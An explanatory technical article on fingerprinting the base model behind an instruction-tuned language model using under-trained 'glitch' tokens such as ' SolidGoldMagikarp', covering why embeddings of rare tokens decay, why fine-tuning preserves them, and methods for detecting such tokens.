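# Identifying the base model behind an instruction-tuned language model from its under-trained tokens

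## Base models, instruction tuning and the tokens that models fail to repeat

Companies often build a chatbot by further training an existing language model, and they don't always disclose which one. An outsider can sometimes identify it from a flaw in the vocabulary. Every language model works with a fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, and a few of them hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. A question containing one of these tokens tends to produce an odd answer, often the same one each time. If an older model responds in the same odd way, the chatbot may have been built from it.

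The best-known case dates from early 2023 and concerns OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a thread of short posts from February, ChatGPT and a related model, text-davinci-003, both very reliably returned "distribute" when users asked them to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the string). Another relative, text-davinci-002, reliably returned "disperse". The older model behind all three, code-davinci-002, frequently produced both words, while OpenAI's instruction-following models outside this group behaved quite differently. The thread gives no counts, but nothing in the string suggests either word, so the fact that four models produced the same two words needs an explanation.

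### From base model to chatbot

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. To make it answer reliably, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on examples of requests with good replies, or on people's judgements of its replies. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model, and changes them.

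Base and instruction-tuned models both process text as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and GPT-3 each have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually one token, often including the space before it, while a rare word is split into several. For each token, the model has an input embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), and an output embedding, used to score the token as a candidate for the next position. Training sets these numbers, but it does little to make a token's input embedding useful if the token hardly ever appears in the training text.

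At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and software then picks one. The user can often set how random the pick is; at "temperature 0" the software always takes the most probable token. Some interfaces also report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 50% has a log-probability of −0.69, 1% has −4.61 and 0.01% has −9.21, so values closer to zero mean more likely tokens. Log-probabilities help trace a model's ancestry because a base model may assign a strange word a probability far above the word's usual one and still almost never output it.

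### How a username becomes a token

GPT-2's tokenizer, like most later ones, uses byte-pair encoding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes this method as a greedy procedure that starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs into new tokens. Developers train the tokenizer separately from the model, generally on less text.

Suppose this smaller text contains the word "gold" six times, "old" three times and "bolt" twice, and that the vocabulary starts with single letters. The pair "o" and "l" appears in all eleven word occurrences, more often than any other pair, so "ol" becomes the first new token.

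| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How "gold" now splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 11 | ol | g, ol, d |
| 2 | ol + d | 9 | old | g, old |
| 3 | g + old | 6 | gold | gold |

After three merges, "gold" has its own entry. The entries from the earlier merges stay in the vocabulary, although "ol" is now used only in "bolt". Suppose the developers then train the model on different text that contains "old" and "bolt" many times but never "gold". The "gold" entry stays in the vocabulary, but the model gets no training on it, which makes it an under-trained token.

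GPT-2's tokenizer numbers its entries in the order they were merged, so its vocabulary preserves traces of the merging process. For example, "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post that traces such strings to their sources, takes the consecutive numbers as a sign that the shorter strings virtually never occurred outside the longest one. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) suggests that "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "inventoryQuantity" and "DeliveryDate" came from the normally hidden code of shopping websites. Such code repeats the same labels on every product page, often enough for them to enter the vocabulary, and is also the sort of material a developer would later filter out.

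"SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a member of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found the name in the code of a program that updates the forum's leaderboard, alongside "TheNitromeFan", "Smartstocks", "RandomRedditorWithNo" and "Adinida", which also caused trouble for GPT-3. One commenter estimated that the leading members had made tens to hundreds of thousands of posts. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, Watkins said that six of the tokens belonged to people in the forum's top ten. Rumbelow said in the same article that OpenAI had probably built the tokenizer on quite raw data, including Reddit oddities, and then trained the model on much more curated data. OpenAI did not reply to the reporter, so this explanation remains an inference for GPT-3.

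Evidence from more open models supports this inference. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same collection of text. Land and Bartolo tested 993 suspicious tokens in GPT-NeoX, counting a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1% chance even after prompts designed to make the model repeat it. They confirmed 10. In OLMo, which another developer trained on different text but with the same tokenizer, they confirmed 178 of 993. StarCoder2's developers published the text used to build the tokenizer for this model of computer code, so Land and Bartolo could also inspect that text directly. One document, which repeatedly strung Latin filler words together to show how long a Java variable name can be, was enough to create several long tokens.

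A token can cause trouble even if it appears occasionally in the training text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports only 13 occurrences of " practition" in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and most of them are misspellings or broken lines. The fragment is almost never needed because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each GPT-2 token and likewise finds that most documented glitch tokens are rare there. For example, "@#&" appears in 25 files. Because OpenWebText is a reconstruction and GPT-3 was trained on different text, these counts provide little direct evidence about GPT-3.

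### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens at SERI-MATS, a training programme for research on AI safety, while developing a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. They sorted the embeddings of GPT's tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, expecting a word typical of the group. Instead, they kept getting the same few strings, which had no visible connection with the groups. Many of these tokens turned out to lie close to the average embedding of the entire vocabulary. In GPT-J, an openly released model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings of all.

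A web search turned up nothing substantial about the strings, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT, which answered "distribute". ChatGPT was changing daily and offered no control over temperature, so they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, and asked it to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens at temperature 0. An automatic comparison of answers with requests ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the remaining tokens in lists of 50, and it failed on 374. They called 241 of these "merely confused". Most were pieces of familiar words that seldom stand alone, such as "bsite", which came back as "website". They called the other 133 "truly weird", and later additions brought the published list to 141. Such tokens are now known as glitch tokens.

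Some of the odd responses were evasions like "I can't hear you". In others, davinci-instruct-beta replaced the token with an unrelated word ("dog" for " DevOnline") or a different glitch token ("SpaceEngineers" for "EStreamFrame"). "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk." Sometimes the output was an unrequested word spelled out letter by letter, and sometimes it was a message that the user lacked authorisation. The token itself triggered these responses. Watkins told Vice that the model would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly, and the reporter found that ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but returned "182" for "TheNitromeFan".

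Such answers were not perfectly stable, which matters if they are to serve as a fingerprint. Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should give the same result, " guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" about as often as to "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that tiny rounding errors decide between options that are almost tied. ChatGPT's answer to " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks, and later it gave no answer. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct-beta still had the problem, and Braun (2025) notes that a chatbot will now explain what "SolidGoldMagikarp" was. That string is therefore of little use on current chatbots, but Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

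### Four claims about two models

Two models that fail on the same strings may be the same model underneath. "The same model" could mean any of four things, though, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Two models that fail to repeat the same token may share a tokenizer, but this is weak evidence that they share a base model, since a tokenizer is a small file that a developer can copy without using the model it came with. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, yet Land and Bartolo describe them as independent models. Their tests confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in both, but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI made the vocabulary. Failure to repeat this string therefore suggests a particular vocabulary and choice of training text, but does not establish a common ancestor.

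Two models may share pretrained weights, meaning that both started from the weights produced by one pretraining run. "Lineage" is best kept for this kind of descent. Models that share a lineage can be siblings. For example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both go back to code-davinci-002, and neither has to be the other's parent. Their vocabularies can also differ. Rakuten 7B, a model for Japanese, builds on the weights of Mistral 7B, and its developers added Japanese tokens and continued the pretraining. Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens for Rakuten 7B include " febbra", which they also list for Mistral 7B, and a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University, which is one of the added tokens.

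A narrower claim is that one model descends from an exact checkpoint of the other. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and a developer may save dozens in a single run and release several. Two chatbots could both return "distribute" even if they descend from checkpoints saved weeks apart. To identify the parent checkpoint, a test would have to detect differences between closely related checkpoints, which is much harder than telling one model family from another.

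Finally, a developer may have trained one model on answers collected from the other. This copies no weights, and the two models can have different tokenizers and different pretraining. Ordinary questions and answers would seldom contain glitch tokens, so there is no strong reason to expect the new model to pick up the other model's oddities, but it could pick up some if the collected examples happened to include those tokens.

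A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reported that the chat service of the search engine you.com turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", as ChatGPT did. The commenter wondered whether the service shared ChatGPT's vocabulary, had arrived at a similar vocabulary from similar text, or was built on ChatGPT in some other way. A shared vocabulary would explain why both services failed on the string, but not by itself why both produced the same wrong word. That fits better with shared weights, or with you.com passing its users' questions to an OpenAI model, though one matching word is not enough to tell which.

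How precisely the base model must be identified depends on who is asking. A company that releases weights under a licence, for example on condition that products name the original model, has to show that a product contains those weights, and a matching tokenizer is weak evidence of that. If the company instead sells access to a closed model and forbids customers to train competitors on its outputs, a test for inherited weights could come back negative even though the company's complaint was justified. Auditors who have safety findings on one release and want to know whether those findings could apply to a product need to identify the exact checkpoint, because a neighbouring one may not have the same defects. Researchers need the exact checkpoint too, because if they compare an instruction-tuned model with the wrong base, they will attribute to the tuning differences that existed before it.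 A customer who has paid for an "in-house" model will mostly want to know whether the weights came from somewhere else, and one who only wants to estimate a bill charged by the token needs to identify only the tokenizer.

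## Why rarely seen tokens behave oddly, and why fine-tuning leaves the oddity in place

Rarely seen tokens produce odd answers because pretraining hardly adjusted the model's weights for them, and the oddity survives because fine-tuning hardly adjusts those weights either. The way a single training step works explains why the adjustments are so small in both cases.

At each training step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at each position is minus the log-probability the model gave to the token that came next, so worse predictions give a higher loss. For every weight, the training software computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls that distance. Most developers also use weight decay,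 which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step so that they don't grow too large. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, applies the decay separately from the gradient, so decay can move a weight whose gradient is zero.

### What happens to the input embedding

In a model with untied embeddings, a token's input and output embeddings are separate vectors. The input embedding enters the calculation only when the token occurs in the batch. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" does not occur, changing its input embedding would change no prediction, so the gradient is exactly zero and only weight decay acts:

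new embedding = old embedding × (1 − learning rate × decay)

Suppose that pretraining uses a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Each step then multiplies the embedding by 0.99997. After 500,000 steps the combined factor is about e⁻¹⁵, or 0.0000003, so a vector that began with a length of 1 has practically vanished. Its direction hasn't changed, because decay multiplies all its numbers by the same factor. In real runs, developers usually raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later, so the exponent is roughly minus the sum of learning rate × decay over all the steps.

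Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this formula against OLMoE, a model whose developers published its training text and settings. They found 251 input embeddings with lengths below one millionth. None of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. Of the 251 embeddings, 250 had almost the same length, between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which is about what the formula gives under OLMoE's training schedule for a token that never received a gradient. The sample covers less than a ten-thousandth of the training text, so absence from it alone doesn't show that the tokens never occurred. The matching lengths are better evidence, because even one late occurrence would have moved an embedding's length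 outside that narrow range.

### What happens to the output embedding

The model predicts the next token from a hidden state, the vector it has computed from the text so far. It multiplies the hidden state with each token's output embedding to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every output embedding therefore affects every prediction, whether or not its token occurs anywhere in the batch. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, write the gradient for one output embedding at one position as

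gradient = (predicted probability − 1 if the token is the correct one, otherwise − 0) × hidden state

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens after "The cat sat on the". It gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.399 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.001, and the correct token is "mat". The gradients for their output embeddings are the hidden state multiplied by −0.4, 0.399 and 0.001, respectively. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the embedding of "mat" towards the hidden state and pushes the other two away, "floor" strongly and " SolidGoldMagikarp" very slightly.

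At another position "floor" may be correct, and training will then pull its output embedding back. If a token is never correct, training only pushes its embedding away. All such tokens are scored against the same hidden states, so their embeddings are pushed in roughly the same direction, away from the average hidden state. Land and Bartolo therefore expect these embeddings to end up pointing a similar way, which gives one way to find the tokens. They also suggest that the model learns to add a constant component to its hidden states that lowers the scores of all these tokens at once.

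These output embeddings don't shrink to near zero as the input embeddings do. Liu and colleagues examined 979 tokens with near-zero input embeddings, taken from many models, and found that 92% had output embeddings at least 0.3 times as long as the median for the vocabulary. Conversely, a model can read a token in training and still give it almost no probability as output. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a marker for the start of a text, which a model reads but never has to predict. According to Land and Bartolo, the marker clearly occurred in Jamba's training, but the highest probability they could get the model to give it was about one in a hundred million.

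An under-trained token's input embedding usually gives the layers above little to identify it by, and its output embedding usually gives it a very low score, so the model can hardly repeat it. The model still has to produce something, and its output depends on the rest of the prompt and on what the layers compute from a vector they never processed in training. The output can be very strange because no training example corrected it. It is also repeatable, because the vector and the layers are fixed once training ends.

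### When one vector serves both purposes

Some models, including GPT-2, tie their embeddings, so each token has one vector that serves as both its input and output embedding. The gradients from both uses are added together. If a token never occurs in the training data, its input embedding gets no gradient, but its output embedding still gets one at every step, so the shared vector keeps changing instead of only decaying.

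Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 openly released models for tokens that ordinary text could produce but whose input embeddings had a length below one millionth. They found none in the 101 models with tied embeddings, but 67 of the 190 models with untied embeddings had some, including Llama-3.1-8B.

But tying does not make the token well trained. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After aligning the vectors mathematically, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The tied vectors had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output embeddings, but only 0.525 to its input embeddings. The two versions were trained on different editions of the same text collection, so tying may not explain the whole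 gap. But when the researchers trained a tied model themselves, about 70% of the gradient signal in the first 1,000 steps came from prediction. For a token that never occurs, the share must be 100%, so when a tied model reads such a token, it uses a vector that training has adjusted only to make the token a less likely prediction.

### Near the centre in two models, far from it in a third

The odd tokens first drew attention because they lay close to the average of all embeddings, but this isn't true in every model. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins measured every token's distance from this average in three models, and found the odd tokens among the nearest in GPT-2 small and GPT-J but among the farthest in GPT-2 XL. They also showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then asked it to copy each of 85 odd tokens.

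| Model | Embeddings | Average distance from centre | Distance of the group with many odd tokens | Odd tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | tied | 3.39 | 1.53 to 1.54 (nearest) | 18 of 85 |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 1.84 | 3.32 to 3.34 (farthest) | 43 of 85 |
| GPT-J | untied | 1.00 | 0.062 to 0.064 (nearest) | 17 of 85 |

The same models repeated 82, 98 and 100 out of 100 random English words. Because GPT-2 XL did best, Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether lying near the centre makes a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to tell, particularly as they also differ in size and one was trained on different text.

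They also suggested that the embeddings of these tokens have stayed close to their random starting values, which the developers may have chosen differently for each model. This could hold for GPT-J, where an unseen token's input embedding receives no gradient. It is less plausible for GPT-2, whose input and output embeddings are tied, so training changes every token's vector at every step.

Within each model, the odd tokens are almost equally far from the centre. In GPT-2, the shared push from the prediction side could explain this, because it would move the unseen tokens together. Whether they ended up near the centre or far from it would depend on where training moved all the other tokens. In GPT-J, the vectors may have shrunk almost to zero, or they may still hold small random starting values, which would also put them at similar distances because random vectors with thousands of numbers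 have nearly equal lengths. Distance from the centre cannot distinguish those possibilities, and it is not a dependable sign of a glitch token either. In GPT-2 small, "inventoryQuantity", one of the shopping-site labels, is among the tokens farthest from the centre, at 5.23.

### Weight decay and how specific the oddity can be

An unseen token's final input embedding depends on how weight decay was applied during training, which developers often leave undocumented. Land and Bartolo asked the developers of several open models about it. In the related GPT-NeoX and Pythia model families, weight decay applies only to weights used in a batch, so the embedding of a token absent from the batch does not decay. OLMo's embeddings had no weight decay in the first version but did in version 1.7, where the embeddings of untrained tokens are close to zero.

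Developers have since gone back and forth on whether to decay embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that decaying them made little difference to performance but was slightly better, so the developers decayed all parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports leaving embeddings out of weight decay because decay had made them very small, which can produce large gradients in the early layers. A run with decay also showed more sudden jumps than a comparable run without it.

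| Model | Decay on input embeddings | Input embedding of a token that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | only for tokens in the batch | low but not near zero |
| OLMo v1 | none | stays at its starting value |
| OLMo v1.7 | at every step | near zero |
| OLMoE | at every step | about 3 trillionths long |
| OLMo 2 | none | stays at its starting value |

These differences should affect how much a set of glitch tokens can reveal about a model, although this is inferred from the training rules, not measured. Each layer of a modern model first rescales its input to a standard size. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant, typically one millionth, to the average squared entry of the vector. The constant has almost no effect on an ordinary vector. But when an embedding has shrunk to a length of 0.0000003, the constant is far larger than the average squared entry, so the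 rescaled vector is still almost zero.

The model then treats the token as nearly blank. Liu and colleagues describe how a transformer's first attention layer, which combines information from different positions, fills such a position with information from the preceding text. Swapping one nearly blank token for another in the same prompt should therefore hardly change the answer, and testing 50 such tokens would reveal little more than testing one.

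If weight decay doesn't shrink the vectors of unseen tokens, each token keeps its own starting vector, which rescaling brings to a normal size. Fifty unseen tokens could then behave oddly in fifty different ways, which would make a much more detailed fingerprint. Whether the starting values determine which wrong word appears is a separate question. Models with tied embeddings probably fall in between, because training pushes their unseen tokens in the same direction, which makes the tokens more alike but doesn't necessarily erase their differences.

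GPT-3's answers varied considerably from one glitch token to another, so its embeddings for these tokens were probably not all close to zero. Rumbelow and Watkins could not check this because OpenAI had not released the embeddings at the time. Some of the tokens may have occurred a few times in GPT-3's training text, which would have been enough to give them distinct vectors even with weight decay.

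### What fine-tuning does to these vectors

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of training step, but with a lower learning rate and far fewer steps. With a constant learning rate of 0.00002, a decay of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, each step multiplies the input embedding of an absent token by 0.999998, and about 99.4% of it remains at the end. The exponent is 0.006, compared with 15 in the pretraining example. The embedding's direction again stays the same, and because the layers rescale their input, an embedding of ordinary size that has lost 0.6% of its length gives them practically the same input as before.

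Developers sometimes run into this slow decay by accident. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adding tokens for Indian languages to a finished model. The developers trained only the new embeddings and set the gradients of the old ones to zero, but weight decay still made the old ones drift by about 4% over 8,000 steps. This corresponds to a learning rate × decay of about 0.000005 per step, the same order of magnitude as in the fine-tuning example. The developers stopped the drift by saving the old embeddings before each step and restoring them afterwards.

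A drift of 4% may be harmful. A companion report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), records that the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 71.5% to 34.0% during the faulty run. But that run also trained thousands of new output embeddings, which competed with the old ones for probability. Ordinary instruction tuning adds few tokens or none, so the comparison is loose.

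Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The frozen weights usually include the input embeddings, so fine-tuning leaves those unchanged. *ToolSense* (2026) covers a variant in which the embeddings remained trainable. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary tokens, the vectors moved by only 0.15% of their length. New tokens added to represent software tools moved up to 22.9 times as far as ordinary ones.

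The most direct evidence of inheritance comes from the survey of open models. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned and distilled versions have the same near-zero input embeddings as their base models. Developers make these distilled versions by training an existing base model on another model's answers.

### Output embeddings can move further

Fine-tuning barely moves an absent token's input embedding in untied models, but its output embedding may move more. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way can produce a step nearly as large as the learning rate. An absent token's output embedding receives such gradients. Over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, one of its entries could in principle move by 0.06, which is more than the typical size of an entry in some models.

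Han and colleagues showed that this drift can make a model worse on its old material. They trained English-centred and multilingual models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and measured the decline. In five of the six model setups, they prevented between 31% and 51% of the decline by freezing the output weights whose gradients were usually smallest, which belong mostly to tokens rare in the new text. Doing the same for input embeddings made almost no difference.

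By contrast, in instruction tuning on Alpaca, a common set of English requests and replies, freezing all the output embeddings prevented only 2.7% of the loss in one untied model and 0.3% in another. The tokens that mattered for the old material also occurred in Alpaca.

This drift has a limited effect on the fingerprint. It makes absent tokens even less likely to appear in an answer, but it does not change the vector through which an untied model reads them. In a tied model that vector drifts too, by an amount that depends partly on the number format. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) compared a tied model of 1.1 billion parameters before and after 2,202 steps of fine-tuning and found that 97.7% of the numbers in the embedding table were identical to the last bit. The table used a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near a typical weight are about 0.00012 apart.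 A single training step was about 0.00001, so rounding erased most updates. This was one run of one model, and developers who keep a more precise copy of the weights during training would not lose small updates this way.

### Related answers, not identical ones

Fine-tuning changes the layers that process these vectors more than the vectors themselves. In Santillana's run, 6% to 15% of the numbers in the attention weights he sampled changed, compared with 2.3% in the embedding table. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the vectors that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B compute at each layer. The two versions' vectors were similar at every depth on ordinary web text, but differed in the later layers when the input was an instruction.

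A request to repeat a glitch token is an instruction. The base model and the tuned model would start from almost the same odd vector, process it similarly at first, and then diverge in the layers that shape the reply. Their answers should therefore be related but not identical. Neither comparison used glitch tokens, so this is also an inference, though it fits the way OpenAI's related models gave the same answers, "distribute" and "disperse", in different proportions.

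The argument assumes that the fine-tuning text does not contain the token. If it does, a single occurrence can matter. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, one AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00002 moves the vector by roughly 0.0013. That is about 0.1% of the length of a vector of length 1, but some 4,000 times the length of one that has shrunk to 0.0000003. One step would therefore give the shrunken embedding a new direction, set by the fine-tuning text, but barely change an embedding that had kept its starting length.

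Liu and colleagues saw such a recovery when they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on text in Telugu, an Indian language. The text contained about 31 tokens with near-zero embeddings, and all of them regained usable vectors the first time the model trained on them. This required a change to the training code. Nemotron is a hybrid model that replaces many attention layers with another kind of layer, and in such models a near-zero embedding can receive a gradient too large for the standard software to handle. The software then sets every gradient in that batch to zero, so the token's embedding doesn't change even though the model has read the token.

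## Finding the under-trained tokens to test with

To use these inherited oddities, a tester first needs a list of tokens that rarely appeared in the candidate base models' training data. Many candidates have public weights, so the tester can search them directly and then try the resulting tokens on the model in question, even if that model returns only text. Land and Bartolo developed a search procedure that checks the vocabulary, ranks the tokens by their embeddings and then prompts the model with those that seem most likely to be under-trained. They also applied token lists from open models to closed ones such as GPT-4.

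### Checking the vocabulary

The first step uses only the tokenizer and removes tokens that no one can test by typing them. Many tokenizers build tokens by merging bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so merging can leave a token that holds only part of a character. Land and Bartolo call these tokens partial UTF-8 sequences, after the standard system for writing text as bytes.

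Other tokens hold complete text, but the tokenizer never produces them. To find these unreachable tokens, Land and Bartolo convert each token to text and run the text back through the tokenizer. If the tokenizer doesn't return the original token, that token is unreachable. The usual cause is a configuration error or a conflict between learned tokens and tokens that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens are unreachable.

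Land and Bartolo leave both groups out of the later steps because they can't automatically build test prompts from them. They list special tokens separately. Developers define these markers by hand, for instance to show where a text begins, and keep some as spares for later fine-tuning. Special tokens are poor evidence of lineage because chat services may filter them out of users' messages, and a developer who fine-tunes a model may start using the spares. Some that should be untrained, such as a marker for hidden words, also occur in training text, probably because programming guides mention them.

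### Ranking the remaining tokens

For a model with untied embeddings, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first:

length of e = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

Here e₁ to e_d are the numbers in the embedding. This also worked for Pythia and GPT-NeoX, where the vectors of unseen tokens are short but not near zero. The first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay on its embeddings, needed the method for tied embeddings.

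The method for tied embeddings relies on the fact that training pushes the output embeddings of unseen tokens in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo take n tokens that the model almost certainly never saw and average their output embeddings to get a reference vector u. They then compute the cosine distance between u and every other output embedding e:

u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (length of e × length of u)

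In the first formula, e₁ to eₙ are whole embeddings. The product e · u is found by multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results. The distance ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the reference vector is (−2, 0). A token at (−3, 0.5) has a cosine distance of about 0.01 from it, so it is a strong candidate for being under-trained. A token at (1, 2) has a distance of about 1.45 and looks ordinary.

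Someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand. Good choices include placeholders such as "unused_token123", rows of the embedding table beyond the end of the vocabulary, and the byte values 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Land and Bartolo also tried removing what all the embeddings had in common before measuring distances, but this did not consistently improve the results.

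### Confirming the suspects

The ranking has no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They use three prompts that make the token very easy to produce and also work on base models. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 examples using the token and leaves the next output blank. Another asks what the token means, after an example whose reply begins by quoting the word. The third repeats the token over and over.

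For each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature 0, and Land and Bartolo record the target token's highest probability at any of the three positions. They confirm the token as under-trained if its highest probability across all three prompts is below 1%. A token that reaches 0.02%, 0.4% and 3% on the three prompts therefore doesn't qualify.

They checked the 2% shortcut on OLMo v1.7, for which they also had counts of how often each token occurred in the training text. They confirmed 191 tokens when they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable ones, and 175 of those (92%) when they tested only the top 2%, or 993 tokens. With rankings based on output embeddings, they confirmed between 177 and 179, which probably explains why their main table lists 178 for this model. The rankings also closely matched how often tokens occurred, from those that never occurred to the most common.

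The prompts can give misleading results. Because they are so repetitive, a model may copy a token correctly in them and still fail to handle it in an ordinary question. A model that strongly favors English may also translate a foreign word every time, and so seem unable to write it even though the word's tokens are well trained.

### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo applied the procedure to about two dozen models. The number of confirmed tokens ranged from a handful to several thousand.

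| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Origin or type of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | built on the text used to train the model |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | small |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | OpenAI's, with 28,000 additions |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | large, with many scripts |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | the same as Gemma 7B's |

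According to Land and Bartolo, the number of under-trained tokens depends mainly on the size of the vocabulary and how closely the tokenizer's training text resembles the model's. Pythia has few because any string common enough to enter its vocabulary was also common in its training text. Llama 2's small vocabulary has less room for rare strings, and its under-trained tokens are mostly long non-English words. Meta took most of Llama 3's vocabulary from OpenAI, including programming fragments such as " ForCanBeConverted" that were apparently rare in Meta's training text. Gemma's large vocabulary contains oddities such as German words spelled with an archaic form of "s".

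The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one has almost four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens, so vocabulary alone doesn't determine the count. Cohere's two Command R models show a similar gap, with 306 in the smaller and 75 in the larger. Model size alone doesn't determine the count either, because the larger Llama 2 model has slightly more than the smaller one.

For some models the counts are minimums. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of candidate tokens, and confirmed 62% of those as under-trained in Gemma 2B and 83% in Qwen1.5 32B. With rates that high, there are probably many more under-trained tokens outside the top 2%.

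### Later detectors and what they count

Later tools search in other ways, but their differing definitions of a glitch have an even larger effect on the results.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 across seven models with three vocabularies. The embeddings of these tokens tended to be close together, so they built GlitchHunter, which groups nearby tokens and tests the groups. It used 73% fewer queries than a test of the whole vocabulary but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

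*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) needs deeper access to the model because it records activations inside the layers while the model processes a sample of tokens already labelled as normal or glitchy. It then trains a simple classifier on those activations to tell the two kinds apart. The labels come from a single request to repeat each token. By that standard, 6,425 of the 32,000 tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B are glitches, whereas Land and Bartolo count 20 for Llama 2 7B. It seems unlikely that a fifth of such a small vocabulary was missing from the training text, so most of these failures probably have other causes.

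*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Starting from one token, it uses gradients to estimate the entropy of that token's 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if all three repetition prompts fail to make it the model's top guess.

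Across ten models, an average of 980 of GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates met this standard, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 83 for GlitchHunter. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's ranking was largest in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, at 532 to 186, so ranking by embedding length can miss many tokens that models fail to repeat. But in Qwen2.5 7B, Land and Bartolo's ranking did slightly better.

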